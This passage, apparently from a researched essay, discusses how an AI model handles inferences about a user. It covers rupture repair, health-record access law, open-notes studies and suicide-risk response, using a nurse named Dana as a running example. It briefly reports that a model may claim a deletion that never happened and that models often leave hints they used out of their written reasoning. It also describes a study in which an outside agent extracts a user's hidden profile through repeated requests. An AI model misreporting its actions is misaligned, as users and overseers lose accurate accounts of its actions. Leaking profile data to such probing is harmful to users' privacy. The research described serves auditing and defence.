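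The assistant can still steer her by what it chooses to offer. A list that began and ended with depression would in effect be a diagnosis. Asking permission also becomes tiresome if the assistant does it before every sentence, and it's unnecessary when the user has just asked the question.

In an early trial in 1993, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared this style with a blunter one. They gave 42 problem drinkers a two-hour check-up that included blood tests and tests of mental functioning. A third had to wait for their results. The others discussed theirs a week later with a counsellor who either listened with empathy or confronted them. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe the confrontation as stressing the evidence of a problem, giving direct advice, and disagreeing with clients who played the problem down. Both counselled groups soon cut their drinking compared with those still waiting.

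Lilienfeld and colleagues write that the confrontational style led to worse drinking after a year, but Miller's team found no significant difference between the two styles in their overall effect on drinking. They did find that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). Confrontation could have caused this by making clients defensive, or, as with transference work, difficult clients may have provoked more confrontation. Assigning clients to a style at random doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the correlation is with what counsellors did in the session, which the client could influence.

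The trial is small, but it doesn't support the idea that people change when someone forces them to face the facts. If Dana plays down her exhaustion, the assistant gains nothing by listing her 3 a.m. messages as proof.

### Ruptures and how therapists repair them

However careful the wording, some inferences will be wrong or unwelcome. In therapy, this can cause a rupture, a strain or breakdown in the alliance. Jeremy Safran and Christopher Muran, who developed much of the research on ruptures, distinguish two forms. In withdrawal, the client moves away from the therapist or the work, for example by going quiet, changing the subject or agreeing too quickly. In confrontation, the client complains about the therapist or the therapy. (This is the client's behaviour, unlike the counsellors' confrontation in Miller's trial.)

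To repair a rupture, the therapist first has to notice it. The therapist then raises it openly, asks how the client experienced it, and accepts responsibility for their own part without becoming defensive. Sometimes clearing up a misunderstanding or changing the task is enough. In other cases, the therapist and client explore what the rupture shows about what the client needs from other people.

In 1996, Louis Castonguay and colleagues studied cognitive therapy for 30 depressed clients. Clients tended to do worse when their therapists put more emphasis on distorted thinking as the cause of their symptoms. In the sessions, the researchers found therapists responding to a client's doubts by pressing that explanation harder. An assistant makes the same mistake when a user rejects an inference and it replies "I understand, but" and goes on defending the inference.

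In a 2018 meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,314 patients, Catherine Eubanks, Muran and Safran found that repairing ruptures correlated with better outcomes at 0.29. That is about as strong as the alliance's correlation with outcomes, and there is the same doubt about whether it causes them. They also combined six studies of training therapists in repair and found a correlation with outcome of only 0.11, which could be due to chance. Repair is probably worth doing, but nobody has shown that teaching it reliably improves therapy.

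*From Alliance to Nexus*, a proposal for classifying AI mental health tools, includes continuous monitoring for misunderstandings and repair of hidden ruptures only at its most advanced level. Systems at that level can do the full range of clinical work without human supervision. A general-purpose assistant has the much simpler task of handling a wrong remark about the user properly. If it explored what Dana's annoyance reveals about her other relationships, it would be making another uninvited interpretation.

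### Dana's message to her partner

Suppose Dana's partner has friends round while she is asleep after three night shifts, and they wake her. She drafts a text to him: "Sorry to bring this up, I know you were having fun, sorry, but maybe let me know next time?" She shows it to the assistant, says she is angry, and asks why her texts to him keep turning into apologies.

She has asked a question about herself, so the guess that she avoids conflict with her partner is finally relevant. The evidence for it is still weak. A poor reply might be:

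"You tend to avoid conflict with your partner. From our conversations, I can see you put his feelings first because you're afraid of losing him. Part of you wants to be heard."

A better one might be:

"Your draft has two apologies and doesn't mention that his friends woke you, so he may not realise you're angry. You also asked me to soften two earlier texts to him. You might be trying to head off an argument, but I only have three texts to go on. Does that fit, or is it something else? Either way, here's a plainer version: 'Your friends woke me after three nights at work and I'm angry about it. Please check with me first next time.'"

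| Poor version | Better version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a verdict on her character | Opens with the words of her draft | She can check the draft for herself, and it matches what she has just said |
| "You tend to avoid conflict" | "One guess is that you're trying to head off an argument" | A guess about a few texts is easier to reject than a trait |
| "From our conversations, I can see" | Mentions the two earlier texts | She can judge how little evidence there is |
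| "You're afraid of losing him" | Left out | Nothing she wrote supports it |
| "Part of you wants to be heard" | Left out | It would fit almost anyone |
| No invitation to disagree | "Does that fit, or is it something else?" | She doesn't have to start an argument to say no |
| No help with the text | A plainer draft | She gets help whether or not the guess is right |

"Does that fit?" on its own would invite a polite yes. Adding "or is it something else?" makes it as easy to give a different explanation as to agree. Asking what Dana thinks before offering any guess would be better still, but she asked a direct question, and replying only with another question could seem evasive.

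### After Dana says no

Dana replies that the inference doesn't fit at all. She and her partner argue often, and they had a row about money on Sunday. She keeps her texts mild because he reads them at work, where his colleagues can see his phone. The assistant now has to notice the rejection, acknowledge it, correct the stored entry and confirm the change.

**Noticing** is easy here because she was blunt. If she had written "ok thanks" and closed the window, the assistant couldn't have known whether she was satisfied, busy or offended. It shouldn't press her for a reaction. It can treat the guess as unconfirmed, avoid repeating it, and let the entry expire.

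The assistant should acknowledge the mistake in a sentence or two, stating what it got wrong and showing that it has understood the user's explanation. A long apology would make the user reassure the assistant, and defending the guess as reasonable would start the argument that the wording of the inference was meant to avoid.

The system should then delete the entry from Dana's profile, because her row with her partner is one of the things the entry's record listed as evidence against it. It should also mark the texts behind the entry so that it doesn't make the same guess from them again. Her reason for keeping texts mild would be useful to remember, but it is a detail about her relationship, so the assistant should ask before saving it.

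The assistant should tell Dana that an entry is gone only after the memory system reports that the deletion succeeded, because a language model can write "I've removed that" even if nothing has been deleted. If the deletion failed, the assistant should tell her and explain how she can delete the entry herself.

The whole repair could then be short:

"I got that wrong. You argue with him in person and keep your texts mild because his colleagues might see them. I've deleted my note that you may avoid conflict with him. Would you like me to remember why you keep your texts mild? For now, you could just text him, 'Can we talk tonight about this morning?'"

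The last sentence helps repair the damage as much as the apology does, because it uses her correction. The plainer draft would have mentioned her anger on a screen that his colleagues could read.

### Repair without giving in

An assistant that learns to back down when it is wrong may also back down when it is right. Suppose Dana, still annoyed, adds that a fourth night in a row won't affect her work because she is used to it. The assistant was wrong about her relationship, but agreeing with her about fatigue just to restore the peace would be sycophantic. It can accept that she copes better than most people and still tell her that tired staff make more mistakes and often don't notice how impaired they are.

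The assistant should concede a point when the user has better evidence about it. Dana knows far more than the assistant about her arguments with her partner. She doesn't have that advantage on the general effects of sleep loss, although as a nurse she may know the research. If she denied that her draft contained two apologies, the assistant could point to them.

Her word about her own life isn't infallible either, since people who avoid conflict may not realise it. Suppose the assistant had put the chance that she avoids conflict at 30%. Suppose also that 40% of people who avoid conflict would deny it, along with 90% of people who don't. After a bare denial, the chance is

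(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%

Dana supported her denial with a specific example, a recent row. If only 5% of people who avoid conflict could describe a row like hers, compared with 60% of other people, the chance that she avoids conflict falls to about 3%. These figures are invented, but they show why a specific counterexample should change the assistant's estimate more than annoyance does. The same reasoning shows what is wrong with the old idea that a client who objects to an interpretation confirms it by resisting. A denial could raise the probability only if people who avoid conflict denied it more often than people who don't, and the assistant has no evidence of that.

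At 16%, the assistant might still have some doubt. It should delete the entry if Dana wants it gone, because she can decide what it remembers about her without proving anything. Deleting the inference that she avoids conflict doesn't commit the assistant to telling her that she handles conflict well.

Therapeutic Assessment also allows for unresolved disagreement. Tharinger and colleagues advise psychologists never to argue when parents reject a finding. The psychologist can put it in more familiar words, ask how the parents would change it, or agree to disagree. But an assistant that rewords a rejected inference and tries again is likely to seem stubborn, because it has no test results to discuss and no session set aside for discussing them. Asking the user for a better explanation is usually enough.

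A designer can test whether an assistant corrects its mistakes without giving in to pressure by having invented users object, in the same irritated tone, to wrong guesses about themselves and to well-supported facts about the world. The assistant should withdraw the guesses and keep the facts. If it treats both alike, it is responding to the tone. The designer should check the memory store directly for the withdrawn guesses rather than rely on the assistant's account, then wait for the next background update and ask for help with another text to the partner. If the reply is gentle about Dana's supposed difficulty with conflict, the assistant withdrew the guess in the conversation but not in the profile.

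## Answering a user who asks what the assistant believes about them

Dana may raise the subject before the assistant does. She might ask what else is in her profile, or type "Do you think I'm depressed?" at the end of a bad week. Patients ask clinicians similar questions, and there is both law and research on what happens when clinicians answer them and when they don't.

### Withholding and concealing

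An assistant withholds an inference if it doesn't volunteer it, and conceals the inference if it hides or denies it when the user asks. For example, an assistant that has inferred Dana is depressed is withholding this if it gives her a lasagne recipe without mentioning depression. It is concealing the inference if she asks whether it thinks she is depressed and it replies that nothing has suggested this.

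An assistant that suspects a user is depressed doesn't mislead her by leaving that out when she asks for a recipe, because she wouldn't read a recipe as a judgment of her mental health. But if she asks what the assistant believes about her, answering "You're just tired" implies that it has seen no sign of anything else, and she may put off seeing a doctor as a result.

Her question also removes most of the assistant's reasons for withholding its guess. It had kept quiet because the remark would have surprised her, she hadn't raised the subject, and she had come for something else. The guess is still weak, but the assistant can tell her how weak it is.

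Refusing to comment can reveal what the assistant believes about a user. Suppose an assistant tells most users that it has seen no sign of depression, but refuses to discuss the matter with users its detector has flagged. Anyone who gets the refusal can work out that they have been flagged, but not that such flags are wrong more often than right. The company could make the assistant refuse everyone, but then nobody would get an answer to a reasonable question.

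The duty to answer covers what the system has stored or used, not every guess it could make. If Dana asks what the assistant knows about her, adding hundreds of new inferences like those from the Reflective Layer would make her actual profile entries hard to find. If she wants new guesses, the assistant can offer some and label them as new.

### What health law lets people see

In the United States, HIPAA gives patients a right to see most of their health records, but not psychotherapy notes. The health department, HHS, defines these as a mental health professional's notes on the conversation in a counselling session, kept apart from the rest of the record. Summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress don't count, so the patient can normally see those. HHS says HIPAA treats psychotherapy notes differently because they are especially sensitive and because they are personal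 notes that usually nobody but the therapist needs.

An AI company that HIPAA doesn't cover might still compare its hidden inferences to a therapist's private notes, but the second reason doesn't apply to those inferences. A profile entry can shape the assistant's answers and perhaps the advertisements a user sees, which makes it more like a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

A US provider can also refuse access when a licensed professional judges that it is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else. HHS's *Under what circumstances may a covered entity deny an individual's request* gives the example of a suicidal patient who would probably take her own life if she saw the information. A mere possibility of harm isn't enough, nor is a worry that the patient will be upset or confused. The patient can have a second professional review the decision.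 The rule itself, GPO's *45 CFR § 164.524* (2020), also protects anyone other than a health care provider who gave information in confidence. Whatever the reason for refusing, the provider must explain it in writing and give the patient the rest of the record.

The UK's test is broader because it includes mental harm. Under *Exemptions etc from the UK GDPR* (2018), the right of access doesn't apply to health data if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm to the physical or mental health of the person or someone else. The exemption also covers confirming that the data exist, so an organisation may sometimes conceal that it holds them. An organisation that isn't a health professional needs a health professional's opinion to rely on the exemption.

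Such an organisation can't simply hand the data over either. It must first be satisfied that the person already knows the information, or have an opinion from an appropriate health professional, obtained within the last six months, that the test isn't met, according to Data Protection People's *Health Data In Subject Access Requests*. ICO's *Health data*, guidance from the UK regulator, gives the example of a doctor's note that an employee gave to an employer, which the employer can return without consulting the doctor. On the same reasoning, an AI company could show Dana an allergy she had mentioned. But if a guess that she is depressed counts as health data, a formal request for it might require a professional's opinion first, which is another reason not to store the guess. Ireland has a similar restriction for serious harm, but since 2022 it has let organisations decide whether to consult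 a health practitioner, subject to conditions, according to the law firm William Fry.

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. They are also entitled to know why the organisation uses the data, who receives it, and where it came from if they didn't supply it themselves. The organisation normally has a month to reply, and the person needn't give a reason for asking. The copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, which could matter for an entry about Dana's partner. National law can add restrictions, as Ireland's does.

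The EU right of access to personal data very probably covers stored inferences. In *YS* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file wasn't personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. But in *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data, because opinions and assessments can relate to a person as much as facts do. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access expressly include inferred data. It is much less clear whether the right covers a conclusion a model reaches while writing an answer but never saves, since the company may have no record to copy.

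### What happened when patients read their notes

*Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)* reports that almost 60% of psychiatric staff surveyed before patients gained access to their notes thought that patients who read them would worry more.

An early test came from OpenNotes, a US movement to let patients read what clinicians write about them. O'Neill, Chimowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Embracing the new age of transparency*, surveyed 85 people who had read their psychotherapists' notes online. Of these, 94% thought open therapy notes were a good idea, and more than half rated the notes very important for feeling in control of their care and for trusting their providers. Two felt offended and seven felt judged. Only 24% of invited patients replied, so the survey may have missed people who disliked what they read.

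A much larger survey, *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* (Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. Its 6,157 respondents in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden had recently received mental health care.

| Experience with the record | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| A very positive experience | 45% |
| A very negative experience | 29% |
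| Found an error | 48% |
| Found something missing | 35% |
| Felt offended | 35% |

At least 69% in each country still agreed that access helped them trust their clinicians more. The survey covered whole health records and included people who had been in hospital or emergency care, which may explain why so many more took offence than in the American study. Offence was lowest in Estonia (18%), where mental health patients can read only summaries of their care. Mental health records also seem to offend people more than other records do. *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, which largely uses the same Norwegian answers, reports that 36% of mental health patients and 12% of other patients took offence.

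Reading their notes seems to have worried fewer people than the Swedish staff feared. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* cites a US survey of over 22,000 patients across all specialties, where 3% to 5% were very confused or more anxious after reading their notes. The paper's search found no documented case of harm. People in mental health care may be more vulnerable than patients in general, but most of those who read their notes seem to benefit. The share who felt more in control of their care ranged from 49% to 93% in the studies that *Sharing Clinical Notes and Electronic Health Records* reviewed.

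An analysis that Fagerlund and colleagues cite traces much of the offence to errors and surprises, labels, and disrespect in the notes. A designer can reduce all of these by having the system write every profile entry as if the user will read it. Letting users read the entries won't be enough to keep them accurate, because 46% of patients who found a mistake or an omission in their notes did nothing about it, so correcting an entry should take one tap or one sentence.

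Letting people read their records can also lead record keepers to put some information elsewhere. In one Norwegian study, several mental health clinicians kept shadow records on their own computers or on paper. A company under pressure to show users their profiles could similarly move awkward inferences to a store that users can't open.

### Diagnoses that psychiatrists kept back

Borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, is among the diagnoses psychiatrists most often keep from patients. *Diagnosing, Disclosing, and Documenting Borderline Personality Disorder* reports a survey of 134 US psychiatrists. At some point in their careers, 57% had not told a patient about the diagnosis, and 37% had left it out of the record. These figures include psychiatrists who had done so only once, so they don't show how many patients were affected. According to *Structural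 stigma and its impact on healthcare for borderline personality disorder*, 60% cited uncertainty about the diagnosis as a reason and 43% cited stigma. The review also describes clinicians who avoided naming the disorder to adolescents by hedging or talking about emerging traits.

Doctors have traditionally defended withholding a diagnosis as "therapeutic privilege", the idea that they may keep information from patients to protect them. Spencer (2024), in *Institutional Epistemic Isolation in Psychiatric Healthcare*, lists the usual arguments: the diagnosis is stressful, it carries a stigma, the patient may react badly, and the diagnosis may be wrong. Spencer replies that the harm comes mostly from stigma and poor explanations, and that secrecy makes the stigma worse by implying that the diagnosis is too terrible to discuss. One patient who was never told their diagnosis concluded that staff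 saw them as an attention-seeker. In a 2017 study that Spencer cites, everyone who learned of a psychosis diagnosis reported less distress afterwards, although distress can also fall with time or treatment.

Secrecy also prevents people from challenging a mistake. *The experiences of autistic adults* draws on interviews with people who had earlier been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder. They described learning of the diagnosis from clinic letters, discharge summaries or a nurse's passing comment, and several thought psychiatrists gave it too readily.

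Spencer's reply answers the worry about stigma better than the worry about uncertainty. A psychiatrist who names a disorder after one meeting may well be wrong, and the label can stay with the patient. But if the patient asks, the psychiatrist can say that they are considering the diagnosis and explain what would confirm it or rule it out. A review that Spencer cites found that disclosure has become more common, with clinicians sharing psychiatric diagnoses with patients in 30% to 65% of cases before 2000 and in 77% to 88% afterwards.

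People may also prefer not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to any information collected about their health, but requires that a wish not to be informed be respected. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited condition, choose not to be tested. The right not to know belongs to the patient, so a clinician can't cite it to refuse someone who asks.

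When a user asks about one part of their profile, the assistant doesn't have to disclose the rest. If Dana asks which foods it remembers, it needn't bring up her relationship. If she asks for everything, it can list the facts she told it, say that it has also made some guesses about personal matters, and ask whether she wants to see them.

### What a user can look up

Even a user who wants to see everything can look up only some of what may affect an answer.

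| Where the information is | Example | What Dana can see | What she can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editable list | Claude's topic files | The text of each file | Any file, for all later conversations |
| A summary | ChatGPT's memory summary | The main points, perhaps without some details | The summary, though source chats may remain |
| Old chats that the assistant can search | Her messages about exhaustion | The messages, without any conclusion | She can delete a chat |
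| The model's internal state during an answer | A guess about her income | Nothing | Nothing directly |

A profile entry is more useful to users when they can also see the evidence for it. In Monteiro and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users, 15 of the 18 participants were troubled by how the system could have known something, not just by what it knew. Some mistakes were obvious once participants could see the source, such as when the system took details from a job advertisement one participant had pasted in and treated them as facts about that person. Another participant wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Others were happy for an inference to exist but wanted to limit who could use it, so a dashboard needs a control for permitted uses as well as a delete button.

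### Beliefs that no list shows

An assistant's choices can reveal what is in a user's profile even when nobody can read the profile. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attack that uses only ordinary requests. Suppose Dana's assistant deals with an event planner on her behalf. The planner asks it to suggest restaurants without mentioning diet, and it picks vegetarian ones. The planner repeats the request to check whether the choice was due to chance, then asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Another vegetarian choice would support the guess that Dana is vegetarian, and a meat-heavy one would count against it.

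The researchers scored attacks from 0 to 1, rewarding claims that matched the hidden profile and penalising false or missing ones. Their own attack scored 0.619 across three memory systems, compared with 0.100 for the best rival. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, it scored 0.500 with no more than three requests, compared with 0.180. The users' histories were synthetic, and the commercial tests covered only facts that the services had definitely kept, so the scores don't measure how much such services store. But they show that a company can hide an inference from Dana that a determined outsider could still extract. An auditor could use the same method on test accounts, and would know that a user's list is incomplete if the assistant's choices consistently depend on something that isn't in it.

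Some inferences about a user exist only inside the model. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied such inferences in three small open models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They gave a model a conversation and recorded its answers to multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. They then trained software to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers and insert them into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation, so that the copy would give the same answers.

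Pushing those numbers towards a different attribute flipped 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. The change was imprecise, since it also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes. It affected ordinary replies too. In one example, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low led the model to suggest cheaper travel.

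This is better evidence than being able to read an attribute from a model's internals. In 2024, Chen and colleagues read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2 with 94% to 98% accuracy, and built a prototype dashboard that showed users such readings during a chat. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that simple counts of words and letter sequences did about as well without a language model. So the accuracies don't show that the model holds beliefs about its user, though they don't rule it out. A dashboard built on such readings could report something that is obvious from the user's wording but doesn't affect the model's answers.

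Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out what it believes about a user. In an experiment described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models reported how heavily they had weighed different factors in a choice. Their reports correlated with the actual weights at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after training on accurate self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed, and notes that models given hints about an answer used them but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions partly because a model may refuse or hedge when asked an open-ended question.

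When a user asks whether a profile entry affected the assistant's advice, the assistant should therefore rely on a log of the entries that the system put into its context. The log can show which entries might have made a difference, but it can't prove that any did. The assistant should also tell the user that it may draw conclusions as it writes and can't give a complete account of them.

### "Do you think I'm depressed?"

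Suppose Dana asks this after another run of nights. Her profile doesn't contain the guess about depression, because the evidence was too weak to save. On the earlier figures for night workers, the messages about exhaustion put the chance at about 12%. Her question is also evidence, since people who are depressed are probably more likely to ask. If 30% of depressed users in her position would ask, and 10% of the others, the chance becomes

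(0.12 × 0.30) / (0.12 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.10) ≈ 29%

Those two percentages are invented, so the assistant shouldn't quote the result to her. It can still take the possibility seriously without treating her question as a confession. A good answer might be:

"It's possible, but I can't tell from what I have. You've sent me three messages at about 3 a.m. saying you were exhausted, but that's the middle of your working day, so your shifts could explain them. You haven't told me much about your mood. I checked your saved memories and found no note about depression, but I can also draw conclusions while answering that don't appear there. Over the past two weeks, have you often felt low, or lost interest in things you usually enjoy? If so, I'd encourage you to see a doctor, and to see one about the tiredness too if it doesn't lift after several days off. You can tell me if I've misread those messages.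 I won't save any of this unless you ask me to."

The two questions about mood and interest come from a standard short screen for depression. Dana can check them against her own experience, and a "yes" would be far better evidence than the times of her messages. If the assistant replied only "I'm an AI and can't diagnose you," that would be true, but it wouldn't answer her question about what the assistant thought. It would also hide the messages that had raised the possibility, much as the clinicians hid a diagnosis when they spoke of emerging traits.

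If an older system had saved "may be depressed", the answer would have to include that entry, its date and the messages it was based on. Dana could then delete it, correct it or stop other features from using it. If the company had a legal reason to keep an entry she disputed, her objection should appear beside it.

The assistant also needs some assurance that Dana is the one asking. In Fagerlund and colleagues' survey, 3% of patients reported that family, friends or others had demanded access to their records, and 11% reported that their records had been seen by someone they didn't want to share them with. Dana's partner could pick up her unlocked phone and ask what the assistant thinks of her relationship. The app can ask for a fingerprint or passcode before it shows saved guesses about sensitive subjects, and explain that the delay is for this identity check.

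## Responding to signs of danger

Suppose Dana writes that she sometimes hopes she won't wake up. The assistant's reasons for keeping a weak guess to itself count for much less here, because she could die if it says nothing. In the formula for deciding when to voice an inference, a very large benefit lowers the threshold. If asking a suicidal person about suicide does 99 units of good and asking someone who isn't suicidal does 1 unit of harm, the question is worth asking once the chance that Dana is suicidal reaches 1%.

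Asking someone about suicide seems to carry little risk. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about them. Asking directly about suicide therefore seems much safer than telling someone they must have repressed a memory.

Signs of danger justify asking Dana early, but involving other people takes much better evidence. Telling her partner that she may be suicidal could humiliate her, or put her in danger if he is violent. If the harm from that mistake is 30 and the benefit is still 99, the threshold for telling him is 30 / 129, or 23%.

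### What therapists have to do

When a client makes a remark like Dana's, a therapist assesses the risk by asking whether she is thinking of suicide, whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out, whether she has tried before, and what has stopped her. Her answers are a better guide to what help she needs than to what she will do. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 365 studies, Joseph Franklin and colleagues found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance.

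The therapist and client then write a safety plan. The best-known version, by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, is a short list of the client's warning signs, things they can do alone, people and places that distract them, people they can ask for help, professionals and crisis lines, and ways to make their surroundings safer. A 2021 meta-analysis by Chani Nuij and colleagues of six studies found 43% less suicidal behaviour among people who received this kind of help. If the danger is immediate, the therapist may have to call emergency services or arrange a hospital admission, sometimes against the client's wishes.

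Some therapists also have a duty to people they have never met. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that therapists must warn an intended victim. It reheard the case in 1976 and replaced the duty to warn with a duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim, which might mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else. Some other states impose a similar duty, and some only permit therapists to break confidentiality. The Texas Supreme Court declined to create a duty to warn in 1999.

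### Which of these duties an assistant can perform

| Duty | What an assistant can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Ask directly, at any hour | See the user, or find out why they have stopped typing |
| Plan for safety | Help write the plan and find a local crisis line | Make sure the user follows it |
| Get emergency help | Urge the user to call, and show the number | Go to the user, or reliably know where they are |
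| Protect someone else | Refuse to help with an attack and try to calm the user | Check whether the threat is real or part of a story |

The company behind the assistant can do some things that the assistant can't. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers could alert the police to an imminent threat of serious harm to others, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The duty in *Tarasoff* arose from the relationship between therapist and patient, so it doesn't obviously bind a company whose software received the threat.

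A user may tell only the assistant about the danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT persona. Her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human who is trained to assess suicide risk and can get them into care. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) also reports repeated warnings in the literature that chatbots are unsuitable for high-risk cases. An assistant should therefore try to get the user to a person who can help, and keep helping until that happens.

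### Advice that comes too early, too late or not at all

Most tests of how chatbots respond to a crisis look at a single reply. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (November 2026), Min, Chandra and colleagues tested what happens over the following weeks. They used chat histories donated by 22 people, with a median of 364 sessions each, to create simulated users who discussed the same events. Varying the users' tone and health literacy produced 1,584 personas. Testing each persona with three types of crisis and three versions of each conversation produced 14,256 simulations.

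Each simulation ran for 60 sessions. One open-weight model, Qwen 3-8B, played the user, and a larger one, Gemma 4-31B, played an assistant with a memory system similar to those in commercial products. In two of the three versions, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through, then either never mentioned it again or returned to it one to three times. The third version had no crisis.

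A third model, Llama 3.3-70B, labelled the user's messages, and fixed rules used those labels to place the user in one of four recovery states. A user moved up a state only after two messages showed evidence for it, and a new crisis sent them back to the start.

| State | What the user's messages show | Advice that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Acute | The crisis is happening now | Getting through the moment |
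| Settling | The crisis has eased but the user is still hurting | Getting through the moment |
| Open | The user reflects on the crisis and wants next steps | Setting up ongoing support |
| Rebuilding | The user is getting help and returning to a routine | Ongoing support or long-term change |

Advice is premature if it is meant for a later state than the user's, such as recommending a long course of therapy to someone in the middle of a panic attack. It doesn't count as premature if the user asked for it, or if someone in acute crisis needs it for their safety. Advice lags if it is meant for an earlier state, such as offering a breathing exercise to someone who wants help finding a therapist. Support is omitted if a session lacks something that clinicians consider critical for safety at that point, such as a crisis resource. The three rates have different denominators:

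premature rate = premature advice / all advice

lag rate = lagging advice / advice given while the user is Open or Rebuilding

omission rate = sessions with an omission / sessions after the crisis or a return to it

Min and colleagues compared advice given after a crisis with advice from calm stretches of the same conversations, matched for topic and recovery state. The rate of premature advice was 0.074 after a crisis and 0.023 in the calm stretches, and it was lower in the calm stretches for all 22 users. The rates across all advice were higher, probably because the matched comparison left out moments of acute crisis. They were 0.208 when the user never returned to the crisis and 0.149 when they did.

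| Measure | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature rate after a crisis | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| Premature rate in matched calm stretches | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Lag rate, user never returns to the crisis | 0.259 | 0.190 | 0.416 |
| Omission rate, user never returns to the crisis | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.827 |
| Omission rate, user returns to it | 0.308 | 0.383 | 0.668 |

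The assistant gave premature advice most often to users whose recovery had stalled, meaning that they came back upset and then disengaged. These users were the least ready for next steps, yet their rate was 0.184, compared with 0.101 for users who were recovering steadily.

The assistant gave actively bad advice in only 1.8% of sessions, and 69% of sessions contained at least one thing the clinicians recommended. Omissions were the larger problem. When users didn't return to the crisis, between 59% and 83% of sessions lacked expected support, most often a follow-up question or a plan for what to do next. A test for harmful replies alone would miss these omissions.

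Users may have wanted some of those omissions, since a person who never mentions a crisis again may not want software to bring it up. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their results as a call for more intervention by default.

In one recovery script, the user claims to be fine while showing signs of distress. The assistant's advice matched the user's state more often in this script (0.894) than in the others (about 0.79). But the scoring rules don't move a user up a state for an unexplained "I'm fine", so an assistant could score well by offering a calming exercise without recognizing that the claim was doubtful.

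The evidence is weaker than the number of simulations suggests, because they all come from 22 people's histories. The users were simulated, the assistant was a single open-weight model, and the criteria came from work with three clinicians. Human annotators agreed with the labels for the type of advice only about 71% of the time. Nobody measured whether premature advice harms anyone. The finding that support is often missing is still useful, because a designer can use the same method to check for this problem in any assistant.

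### What companies do when earlier chats suggest risk

**Carrying context forward.** A question that seems harmless on its own can be dangerous if the user talked about suicide the day before. ChatGPT's temporary safety summaries are meant to help the model connect the two and refuse dangerous details or direct the user to help. OpenAI reports that in internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. If these are relative gains, 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate, but users in its tests had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries.

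**Contacting someone the user chose.** OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect what the user is going through, but doesn't publish how often that happens.

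The feature helps only people who have set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer created a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the reply suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said adoption was good but gave no numbers. People in support groups for suicidal thoughts had told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

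**Estimating age.** OpenAI gives users a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections if its system estimates that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include what users discuss and what time of day they use it. Dana's hours are unusual, so a system that relied heavily on timing could misjudge her age. Misclassified adults can correct the error with a selfie or an official ID, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some object to handing over more personal data to fix OpenAI's mistake.

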